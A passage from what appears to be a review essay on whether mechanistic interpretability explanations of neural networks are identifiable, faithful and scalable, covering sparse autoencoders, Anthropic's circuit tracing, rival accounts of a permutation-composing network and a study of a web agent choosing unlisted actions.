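2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's next step. If each output has some pattern that produces it, the map can then translate the algorithm's answer into a pattern that makes the network give that answer. The network behaves as if it were running the algorithm, although the map has done the calculation.

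The example network violates the second assumption. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no map, however complicated, can recover from the hidden units which input was on. An explanation in which the hidden units store the value of a is therefore false, which shows that the theorem doesn't make every explanation of every network unfalsifiable. But Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to keeping all the information in their input, and prove that transformers almost certainly keep all of it before training, if one ignores rounding.

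A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. They tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. Only the two larger models had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained, randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

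They also followed the largest of these models through training. It started to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most complicated map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, even before training began. A linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

This seems to be a good argument for using linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues lean toward that conclusion, but they could not justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. There is also strong evidence that language models store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss these. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps must assume something about how the network stores information, while those who allow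 any map can find whatever algorithm they look for. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier and never settled it. The concern was that a complicated probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the model.

The experiments suggest a partial solution. The maps worked on new sentences that used familiar names, but failed when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training. A map that has found a real mechanism for handling names should work regardless of which names are used. Testing a map on new kinds of input, and on a randomly initialised network, would have exposed these false matches, although passing both would not prove that a match was the only one.

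### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

A dispute about a very small network shows how rival explanations arise in practice. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles and 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can test every input. Mathematicians also understand the task thoroughly, as part of group theory.

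Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A shuffle x can be represented by a matrix ρ(x), a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two input shuffles a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

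score(c) = tr( ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹) ).

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's main diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels the effect of a and b and leaves the matrix for "no change", which has the largest trace, so the right answer gets the highest score.

As evidence, they found that two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and that removing the rest did not make its answers worse. They also recovered the expected matrices from the hidden units' activations. When they ablated the part of those activations that corresponded to the product of the main family of matrices, the network did worse than guessing.

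In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

One kind of neuron in their account adds a contribution from each of two shuffles. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on whether that place is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second shuffle moves a card from some place into place 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on whether the card came from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The contributions cancel exactly when the two places are the same, which means the two shuffles together take the card from place 5 to place 1. The neuron then stays at zero, so an active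 neuron rules that move out. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can compute where every card has gone.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a shuffle is odd or even, where each matrix is a single number. They also showed how Chughtai and colleagues could have found evidence that it does. Mathematically, a neuron that responds to cosets must also correlate with certain families of matrices. The earlier evidence was therefore mostly accurate but consistent with both explanations.

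One experiment by Stander and colleagues favoured the coset account. When a neuron's two contributions add up to a negative number, ReLU turns it into zero, which is also the output when the places match. If the coset account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2, should remove this ambiguity and help the network. Most changes to a trained network damage it, but this one left accuracy at 100% and reduced the remaining error, which Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict.

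In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third account, the ρ-set circuit. They supported it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. According to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, this work showed that both earlier accounts were partly correct, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

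Critics can point out that both of the earlier papers had passed peer review and had used ablations, on a network far simpler than any deployed system. Stander and colleagues also warned that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until thoroughly tested. But this case is less discouraging than the count of 45,543 interpretations, because the rival explanations led to different predictions and researchers found an experiment that could distinguish between them.

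### Different features from the same model

Chughtai and colleagues also trained the shuffling network 50 times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights. The runs varied in which families of matrices they used and how many. This limits how far an explanation of one network applies to another, but it is not a failure of identifiability, because the networks themselves may have differed.

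Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce different explanations of the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations, starting from different random seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An older SAE design was more stable across seeds than the newer one that had largely replaced it.

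Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with few active features. Suppose a model processes pictures of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. One dictionary might have the features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each picture. Another might have a separate feature for each of the four combinations, with only one active for each picture. Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly. The second is sparser, so training would select it over the first, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

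In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the features of another to see whether those features could be broken down further. Many could. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, and some of these carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. An SAE's features are therefore neither a complete list of what the model represents nor the smallest units of that representation.

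The features can still be useful. "Einstein" is a sensible concept even if it can be divided, just as a city is a sensible unit on a map that could also show streets. But the results undermine any claim that depends on the dictionary being the right one, such as a count of a model's concepts or a statement that a certain feature is *the* representation of honesty in the model. A researcher who finds an interesting feature can at least train a few more SAEs to see whether it reappears.

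### Can several explanations be correct?

One reply is that many scientific phenomena have more than one good explanation. A biologist can explain a heartbeat through the chemistry of muscle cells or through the heart's job of pumping blood, and neither explanation refutes the other. Philosophers call this explanatory pluralism. It suits interpretability because one researcher may want to know which components matter, while another may want to know what algorithm they carry out.

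Méloux and colleagues designed their experiments to address this reply, keeping the behaviour to be explained and the type of explanation fixed so that the rival explanations answered the same question. But a stronger version of the reply remains. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Perhaps interpretability researchers can do the same, and ask only that an explanation help them predict and control the model.

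This works as long as the explanations make the same predictions. The arithmetical and logical accounts of h1 are interchangeable when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but the logical account gives the wrong answer for the input (2,0). Likewise, the translation model in the previous section was biased if its neuron detected doctors, but not if it detected men. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) compared methods for explaining models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and found that the methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A biologist who wants to know which stretch of DNA is responsible can't treat contradictory explanations as equally correct.

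Pluralism is a good defence of explanations that differ only in their terms. It does not help a safety team much, because the team cares about unusual situations, where rival explanations that agree on all the available data may well disagree.

### Claiming only what the evidence identifies

Researchers can also respond by making narrower claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want them to state exactly what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions they have in mind, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They call a set of such explanations an equivalence class. The evidence may establish that the correct explanation is in the class without showing which one it is.

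In the example network, even complete data on inputs of 0 and 1 can't distinguish the arithmetical account from the logical one. Both accounts agree that ablating h2 on the input (1,1) raises the output from 0 to 2, so the data does identify that effect. A researcher can safely report it, but she would go beyond her evidence if she reported that h1 represents "or plus and".

Joshi and colleagues analyze a language model that refuses harmful requests. They sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case.

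| What the researcher has shown | What she may claim | What she may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer correlate with refusal | One can detect refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the model's refusal mechanism, or the effect will carry over to new attacks |
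| On one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

They apply the same reasoning to SAEs. A low reconstruction error shows that a set of features describes the activations well, but not that it is the only set that does. Better data can reduce the number of possible explanations. They describe a type of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale. But if the mood of the texts always changes with their topic, no amount of such data will separate the two.

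This advice is sound and would prevent many overstatements with little effort, but it does not give people everything they wanted from interpretability. The claim "This intervention increases refusals on the prompts we tried" adds little to what a behavioural evaluation could show, apart from a way to control the model. Researchers who want to predict how the model will respond to a new attack need an explanation that holds beyond the tested prompts, so they have to rule out some of the rival explanations.

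### Correction by later work

Defenders can also say that rival explanations are a normal stage of research, in which scientists propose theories, others find problems, and better theories replace them. Research on the shuffling network fits this pattern, since Stander and colleagues tested an earlier explanation and a third group then improved on both groups' work.

But that network was unusually easy to study. Stander and colleagues note that they had access to every possible input, a small model, and a large body of mathematics about the task. They still found the project difficult, and it took extensive effort to work out why their conclusions differed from those of Chughtai and colleagues. Researchers who study a circuit in a commercial language model have none of these advantages, and fewer people are likely to repeat their work in the same detail.

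Researchers also need to hear about problems before they can correct them. Lan and colleagues complain that replications, negative results and criticisms of published work often end up in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where most researchers never see them. They propose a public platform where anyone could attach such results to a paper at any time, and which the field could use to develop shared guidelines for auditing claims. This could make disagreements visible sooner, but someone would still have to design the experiment that decides between two explanations. For the shuffling network, it took three papers over 20 months to get from the first explanation to one that reconciled it with its rival.

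## Does the explanation describe the model or a simplified copy of it?

Many explanations of language models come from studying a separate network that imitates part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A researcher who reports that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, has usually found that feature in such a network. So an explanation can be accurate and testable but describe the imitation instead of the model.

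Researchers accept this risk because a language model's own neurons are hard to interpret. The model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. MLP neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers replace them with features.

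Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the equations for the two main designs. An SAE takes the activations x at one point in the model and computes

features = φ(W_enc × x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec × features + b_dec ≈ x

The W's are grids of weights and the b's are constants, and the SAE learns both in training. The SAE gives each feature a score, and φ sets most of the scores to zero. Each remaining feature has its own pattern of activations, and the SAE adds these patterns up to reconstruct x. One SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, describes 768 activations with 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical input.

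A transcoder has the same design, but it takes the input of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

W_dec × φ(W_enc × x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

An SAE therefore describes the activations at one point, while a transcoder replaces a step of the calculation. Training either one reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the two sides of the ≈ sign.

### A perfect score from a different computation

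A replacement model can have no reconstruction error on any tested input and still compute its answers differently. Recall the small network with h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1) and output h1 − 2 × h2. Suppose a researcher trains a replacement for it and gets

g1 = ReLU(a − b)

g2 = ReLU(b − a)

output = g1 + g2

| a | b | Original output | Replacement output | Active in the original | Active in the replacement |
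|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | h1 | g1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | h1 | g2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | h1, h2 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | h1, h2 | g1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | h1 | none |

On the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, the replacement gives exactly the same outputs as the original. It is also easier to read, since g1 means "only a is on" and g2 means "only b is on". But the replacement compares its inputs, whereas the original adds them. Someone who read the replacement would explain the output for (1,1) by saying that neither feature is active, but in the original two units are active and one cancels the other. The outputs differ only for inputs such as (2,0).

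Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing* that their replacement model could have zero error on its training data and still have learned a fundamentally different function from the original model. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the replacement match the original at every layer, not just in its final output, but they don't claim to eliminate it.

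### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing is Anthropic's method for following how a language model gets from a prompt to its next token. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

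A replacement model with errors in every layer can behave very differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using prompts where the model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt they study:

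1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its activations and attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add a fixed error term wherever its output differs from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them constant.
3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of the arrow from a feature s to a feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight connecting them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
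4. They remove the less influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

They call the result an attribution graph. In an invented example, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 1.0 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. The graph then explains five-sixths of the "Austin" feature's input.

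The corrected copy always matches the original's output for the prompt, but this is no evidence that it works the same way. The error terms make up any difference, so the outputs would match even with a terrible transcoder. In the table above, the replacement outputs 2 for (2,0) and the original outputs 0, so the error term is −2. If a drops from 2 to 1.9 and the error term stays fixed, the original's output rises to 0.1, while the corrected copy's falls from 0 to −0.1.

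### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one cannot trace it any further. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features alone. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request written with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

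Holding the attention patterns constant causes a different problem. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. For example, given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an induction head found that word by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before.

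When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on option B but did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

The graphs also show only active features, although a model may give an answer because some feature is inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer may require finding out what suppressed those features.

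A graph that is easier to read may be less accurate. When the researchers asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a replacement model with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This made the graph much simpler, but it also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If those features also strengthen each other in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

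### Testing the graphs on the original model

Anthropic's researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing activations in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also suggested a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

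Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because the answer came from the original model and a wrong account would have been unlikely to predict it.

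Some of the checks are less demanding. If a graph has arrows from feature A to B and from B to C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, since the same fixed connections determine both the arrow and the result of the test. The effects on C and on the model's answer are more informative. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, instead of switching them off, to get a visible effect, and they usually chose the layer where the intervention worked best.

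For the problem 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit has its own path, but it could not reliably predict the digit.

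Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the effects. They then made the same changes to the original model and the corrected copy. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over the following layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

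Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This measures how often the researchers learned something, not how often the graphs were right. They also say that the published cases are successes, and that each captures only a small part of what the model does. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

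Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method. The graphs are therefore less likely to result from quirks in one laboratory's software. But a replication that uses the same kind of replacement model can easily have the same errors.

### An intervention can create its own pathway

Experiments on the original model can mislead too. An invented network with one input, a, and three units shows how the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 can arise, in which a patch along one direction activates a pathway that the model does not normally use:

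p = a

u = a

d = 0

output = p + d

The input reaches the output through p. The unit u also copies the input, but nothing uses that copy. The unit d is always 0, although it would affect the output if it ever changed.

A researcher tests whether the network stores a along the direction in which u and d increase equally. When a = 1, the pair (u,d) is (1,0), and its component along this direction is (0.5,0.5). She copies that component into a run where a = 0, and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. This result is misleading evidence that the network stores a along this direction. Nothing uses u, and d is 0 in both runs, so copying either one alone has no effect. Copying the component changes the output only because it uses the information in u to raise d to 0.5.

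The invented network shows that the illusion is possible, but not that it is common. It therefore cannot settle the dispute with Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. It does suggest checking whether the parts of a direction have any effect separately, and whether the patched activations ever occur in normal use (in this network, d is never 0.5 in normal use). The second check also matters for circuit tracing, where researchers often push features well outside their usual range.

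### Features that change with the wording

One might expect a replacement model to have much the same active features for two sentences that mean the same thing. Ladner and Althoff tested this in a September 2026 preprint, using SAEs and transcoders for five small open models: GPT-2, two of Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word in each, and paraphrased at three levels. The mildest replaced one word before it with a synonym, the next replaced all the content words before it, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence.

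They compared the 20 strongest features before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list. If two lists of 20 share k features, the index is

J = k / (40 − k).

An index of 0.27 therefore means the lists share eight or nine features, and 0.62 means they share about 15. The table gives the result for the layer with the least overlap.

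| Replacement model | One synonym | All earlier content words | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
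| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

These figures are worse than a reader should expect from ordinary rewording, because Ladner and Althoff took the range of activations that the paraphrases produced and searched it for the point with the least overlap, which need not correspond to any real sentence. But their search may have missed even worse points.

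The features may also have changed because the model's behaviour did. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym, and a faithful replacement model should reflect such changes. A replacement model whose features never changed would score a perfect 1 but would be useless for explaining GPT-2. So low overlap is a problem for anyone who relies on the feature labels, but it does not by itself show that the replacement model is unfaithful.

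To measure faithfulness more directly, Ladner and Althoff asked how far the replacement's output could be from its target anywhere in a range of inputs. In the small example, the replacement has no error when a and b are each 0 or 1, but if they can take any value in between, the maximum error is 1, at (0.5, 0.5). The maximum is too hard to calculate exactly for a language model, so the researchers searched for large errors to get a lower bound and used a mathematical proof to get an upper bound. For GPT-2, they found substantial errors in every layer and larger ones in later layers. Both bounds grew, so the increase was not just due to a weakness of the proof.

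They then retrained the SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the errors possible across a range of inputs. This reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from about 74 to 14, which should make the SAE easier to interpret.

The training did little to stabilize the features. Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 would survive every change in the range. They attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording, which is plausible but not established, since most of the one-synonym paraphrases left GPT-2's prediction unchanged. The retrained SAE also reconstructed the unmodified sentences slightly worse. For very small changes to the activations, the typical proven limit rose from about 11 to 30, so the retrained SAE had a weaker guarantee close to the original sentence.

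### When an approximation is good enough

Defenders of replacement models can point out that scientists often use approximations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but engineers know roughly when it fails and use it anyway. Similarly, the replacement that compares a with b works for someone who will only use 0s and 1s, as long as they know it fails for other values.

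This defence is reasonable if researchers measure and report the error, as Anthropic does with its error terms. For the scrambled request, these terms made it obvious that the graph could not explain the refusal. Without them, the graph might have looked complete. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem in the field.

A low average reconstruction error on ordinary text is weak evidence that the copy matches the model on unusual prompts or under interventions. The error terms also don't cover attention, because the corrected copy takes its attention patterns directly from the original. Even with no error terms, the graph for the multiple-choice question would still have left out how Haiku chose the answer.

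A replacement model can lead researchers to a true finding even if it is inaccurate in places. The transcoder for Haiku had an error of about 22%, but researchers used it to decide where to look. They then tested the claim that Texas features influence the answer "Austin" on Haiku itself, in the experiment that produced "Sacramento", so the claim does not depend on the transcoder being accurate everywhere.

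## Is the research too narrow to apply to deployed systems?

In the experiment that changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", researchers explained one word of output after a short prompt. Much of the evidence in interpretability comes from similar cases, where researchers choose a task with a clear answer, often in a small model, and explain the next token. Critics doubt that these findings apply to deployed systems, which may write thousands of tokens, search the web and edit files before finishing a job.

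### The original complaints

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* and called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". One of their complaints was that researchers often tested methods on small networks that read handwritten digits, and success there may not carry over to larger tasks. For example, capsule networks, a design whose parts are easier to interpret, did impressively on digits but had not become competitive on large collections of photographs.

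Another complaint was that many papers cherry-picked a method's best results, which can lead readers to overrate the method. Räuker and colleagues also feared that the field would gradually come to favour methods that explain the simple parts of a network but are useless for the complicated parts. They wanted researchers to pick neurons or tasks at random, or let an opponent pick them, and to state openly if a method works only in limited cases. Anthropic later estimated that its graphs gave insight for about a quarter of prompts, which partly meets these requests, although its researchers chose the prompts.

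Stephen Casper, who worked on the survey, developed the criticism in a 2023 blog series, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He noticed that well-known circuit papers did not explain their choice of task, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had tried several and kept the one that worked.

Casper's main objection was that researchers studied tasks with simple solutions. To explain a mechanism, a researcher has to guess what program the network is running and then test the guess. Guessing is easy if the task is simple enough for a person to write the program, so success is weak evidence that anyone could do it for a hard task. But people use neural networks for problems they cannot write a program for. Casper therefore expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to have complicated causes, and wanted researchers to automate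 the guessing.

This criticism is a little unfair to some of the toy studies. Modular addition is easy to program, but few people would have guessed that a network trained to do it would use a Fourier transform. Still, the researchers could draw on well-understood mathematics to recognise the transform, and there is no comparable theory of how to give good legal advice.

Casper also thought that safety researchers had too little contact with older work. Computer scientists had been studying "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several factors, since at least 2012, years before safety researchers began to write about polysemantic neurons. Interpretability researchers now acknowledge such debts. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, and compare the search for circuits with work from the same decade that extracted simple state machines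 from recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. Safety researchers probably wasted some effort on rediscovery, but the history also suggests that ideas from very small networks can remain useful decades later.

### A large model with a tidy task

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) addressed the complaint about model size by studying Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. That is about 600 times as many as in the version of GPT-2 where other researchers had found a well-known grammar circuit.

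Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because only the largest Chinchilla model could answer them properly. When it had to give the letter of the right answer, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter, but not how it identifies the right answer.

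Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with an MLP and 64 attention heads, and each head selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Patching each of these 5,200 components on 128 prompts would have taken 665,600 runs. The researchers instead calculated how much each component directly added to the score of the right letter, which takes only one run per prompt. They then patched the top 45, which accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the activations of all 45 from a question with a different answer, Chinchilla usually gave that question's letter.

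The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads find the letter by its place in the list, such as "second item". They reduced the signals the heads use for this to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. They then varied the format of the questions.

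| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the answers | The simplified signals still worked |
| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P | They recovered only a third to a half of the performance |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The result for random letters shows that "second item" is only part of the explanation, and that the heads also use something specific to A, B, C and D. The result for numbers is weaker evidence against the explanation, because Chinchilla could not do the task well.

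The techniques worked on a much larger model, but the researchers still had trouble explaining what the components they found did. They also called the work very labour-intensive, although it covered only the last steps of one task. Räuker and colleagues had warned about the amount of labour involved, and wanted people to check explanations produced by software instead of coming up with each one themselves.

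### What deployed systems add

Long written reasoning multiplies the amount of computation researchers have to explain. Lieberum and colleagues count each component separately at every token, since it may do something different at each one. In a model of Chinchilla's size, that makes 520,000 units to consider for a 100-token question and 52 million for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Each token the model writes also becomes input for later ones, so explaining one token covers one of thousands of steps.

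A model's input is harder for researchers to control when the model uses tools. In a typical patching experiment, the researcher writes two prompts that differ in a single word. An agent's input includes web pages, error messages and the results of its own earlier actions. If the agent clicks a different link in the second run, everything after that may differ too.

Many recent large models also use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router picks two experts out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs in one layer and 784 combinations across two layers. A circuit that a researcher finds on one set of prompts may include experts that never run on another set. Patching is also harder to interpret, because changing an activation may lead the router to choose different experts in later layers.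 The router's choices are easy to record and may provide useful clues, but researchers who developed their methods on GPT-2 did not have to deal with them. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods to designs other than transformers as a further open problem.

### An agent that chose options that did not exist

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the standard interpretability methods on a realistic failure. They had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions and told the model to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list. For example, when its task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into an unlisted search box when it could have clicked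 on "Shop".

One method that worked well was a probe that Aghzal and colleagues trained on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one hallucinated action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers translated the activations in late layers into words, the hallucinated cases tended to produce "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The model had apparently settled on a reasonable plan without accounting for what the page allowed.

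They then trained a probe at the point where the model begins to name its target on the page, and used it to steer the model. This turned 85% of hallucinated actions into valid ones, but also turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. "Valid" only means that the action was on the list, so a corrected action might still be useless for the task. Steering at twice the best strength corrected no hallucinated actions and made 97% of the valid ones invalid.

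The search for responsible components went much worse. Earlier researchers had found that weakening certain MLPs and strengthening certain attention heads reduced hallucinations when a model answered questions from retrieved documents. Aghzal and colleagues tried dozens of such combinations on the agent. The best one corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones. The table shows what these rates would mean for 1,000 actions.

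| Intervention | Corrected | Spoiled | Hallucinated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 326 |
| Best change to components | 29 | 16 | 313 |
| Steering | 278 | 47 | 95 |
| Steering, with the list in a new format | 189 | 47 | 184 |

For the last row, the researchers presented the same kind of list as numbered text instead of JSON, a data format. Steering corrected only 58% of hallucinated actions. (The row assumes that the model hallucinates equally often in both formats.) The percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 hallucinated actions in the old format and 31 in the new one, so the 27-point drop has a margin of error of about 20 points. The drop is still probably real, and it suggests that the direction partly represented the format, not just hallucination.

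Aghzal and colleagues also looked for the part of the prompt that caused the problem. Where the model had written "Search", they scrambled different parts of the prompt and then restored the original activations. The list of actions mattered far more than the task description, but they could not tell which property of the list was responsible. The relevant part of the prompt also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same target and could recover the name from its history when the researchers scrambled the list.

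To get a cleaner comparison, they took steps where the model had made a valid choice, removed that choice from the list and ran the model again. This caused a hallucination only 38% of the time. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in just 28% of cases, so few pairs could still be compared. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not help, because the ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

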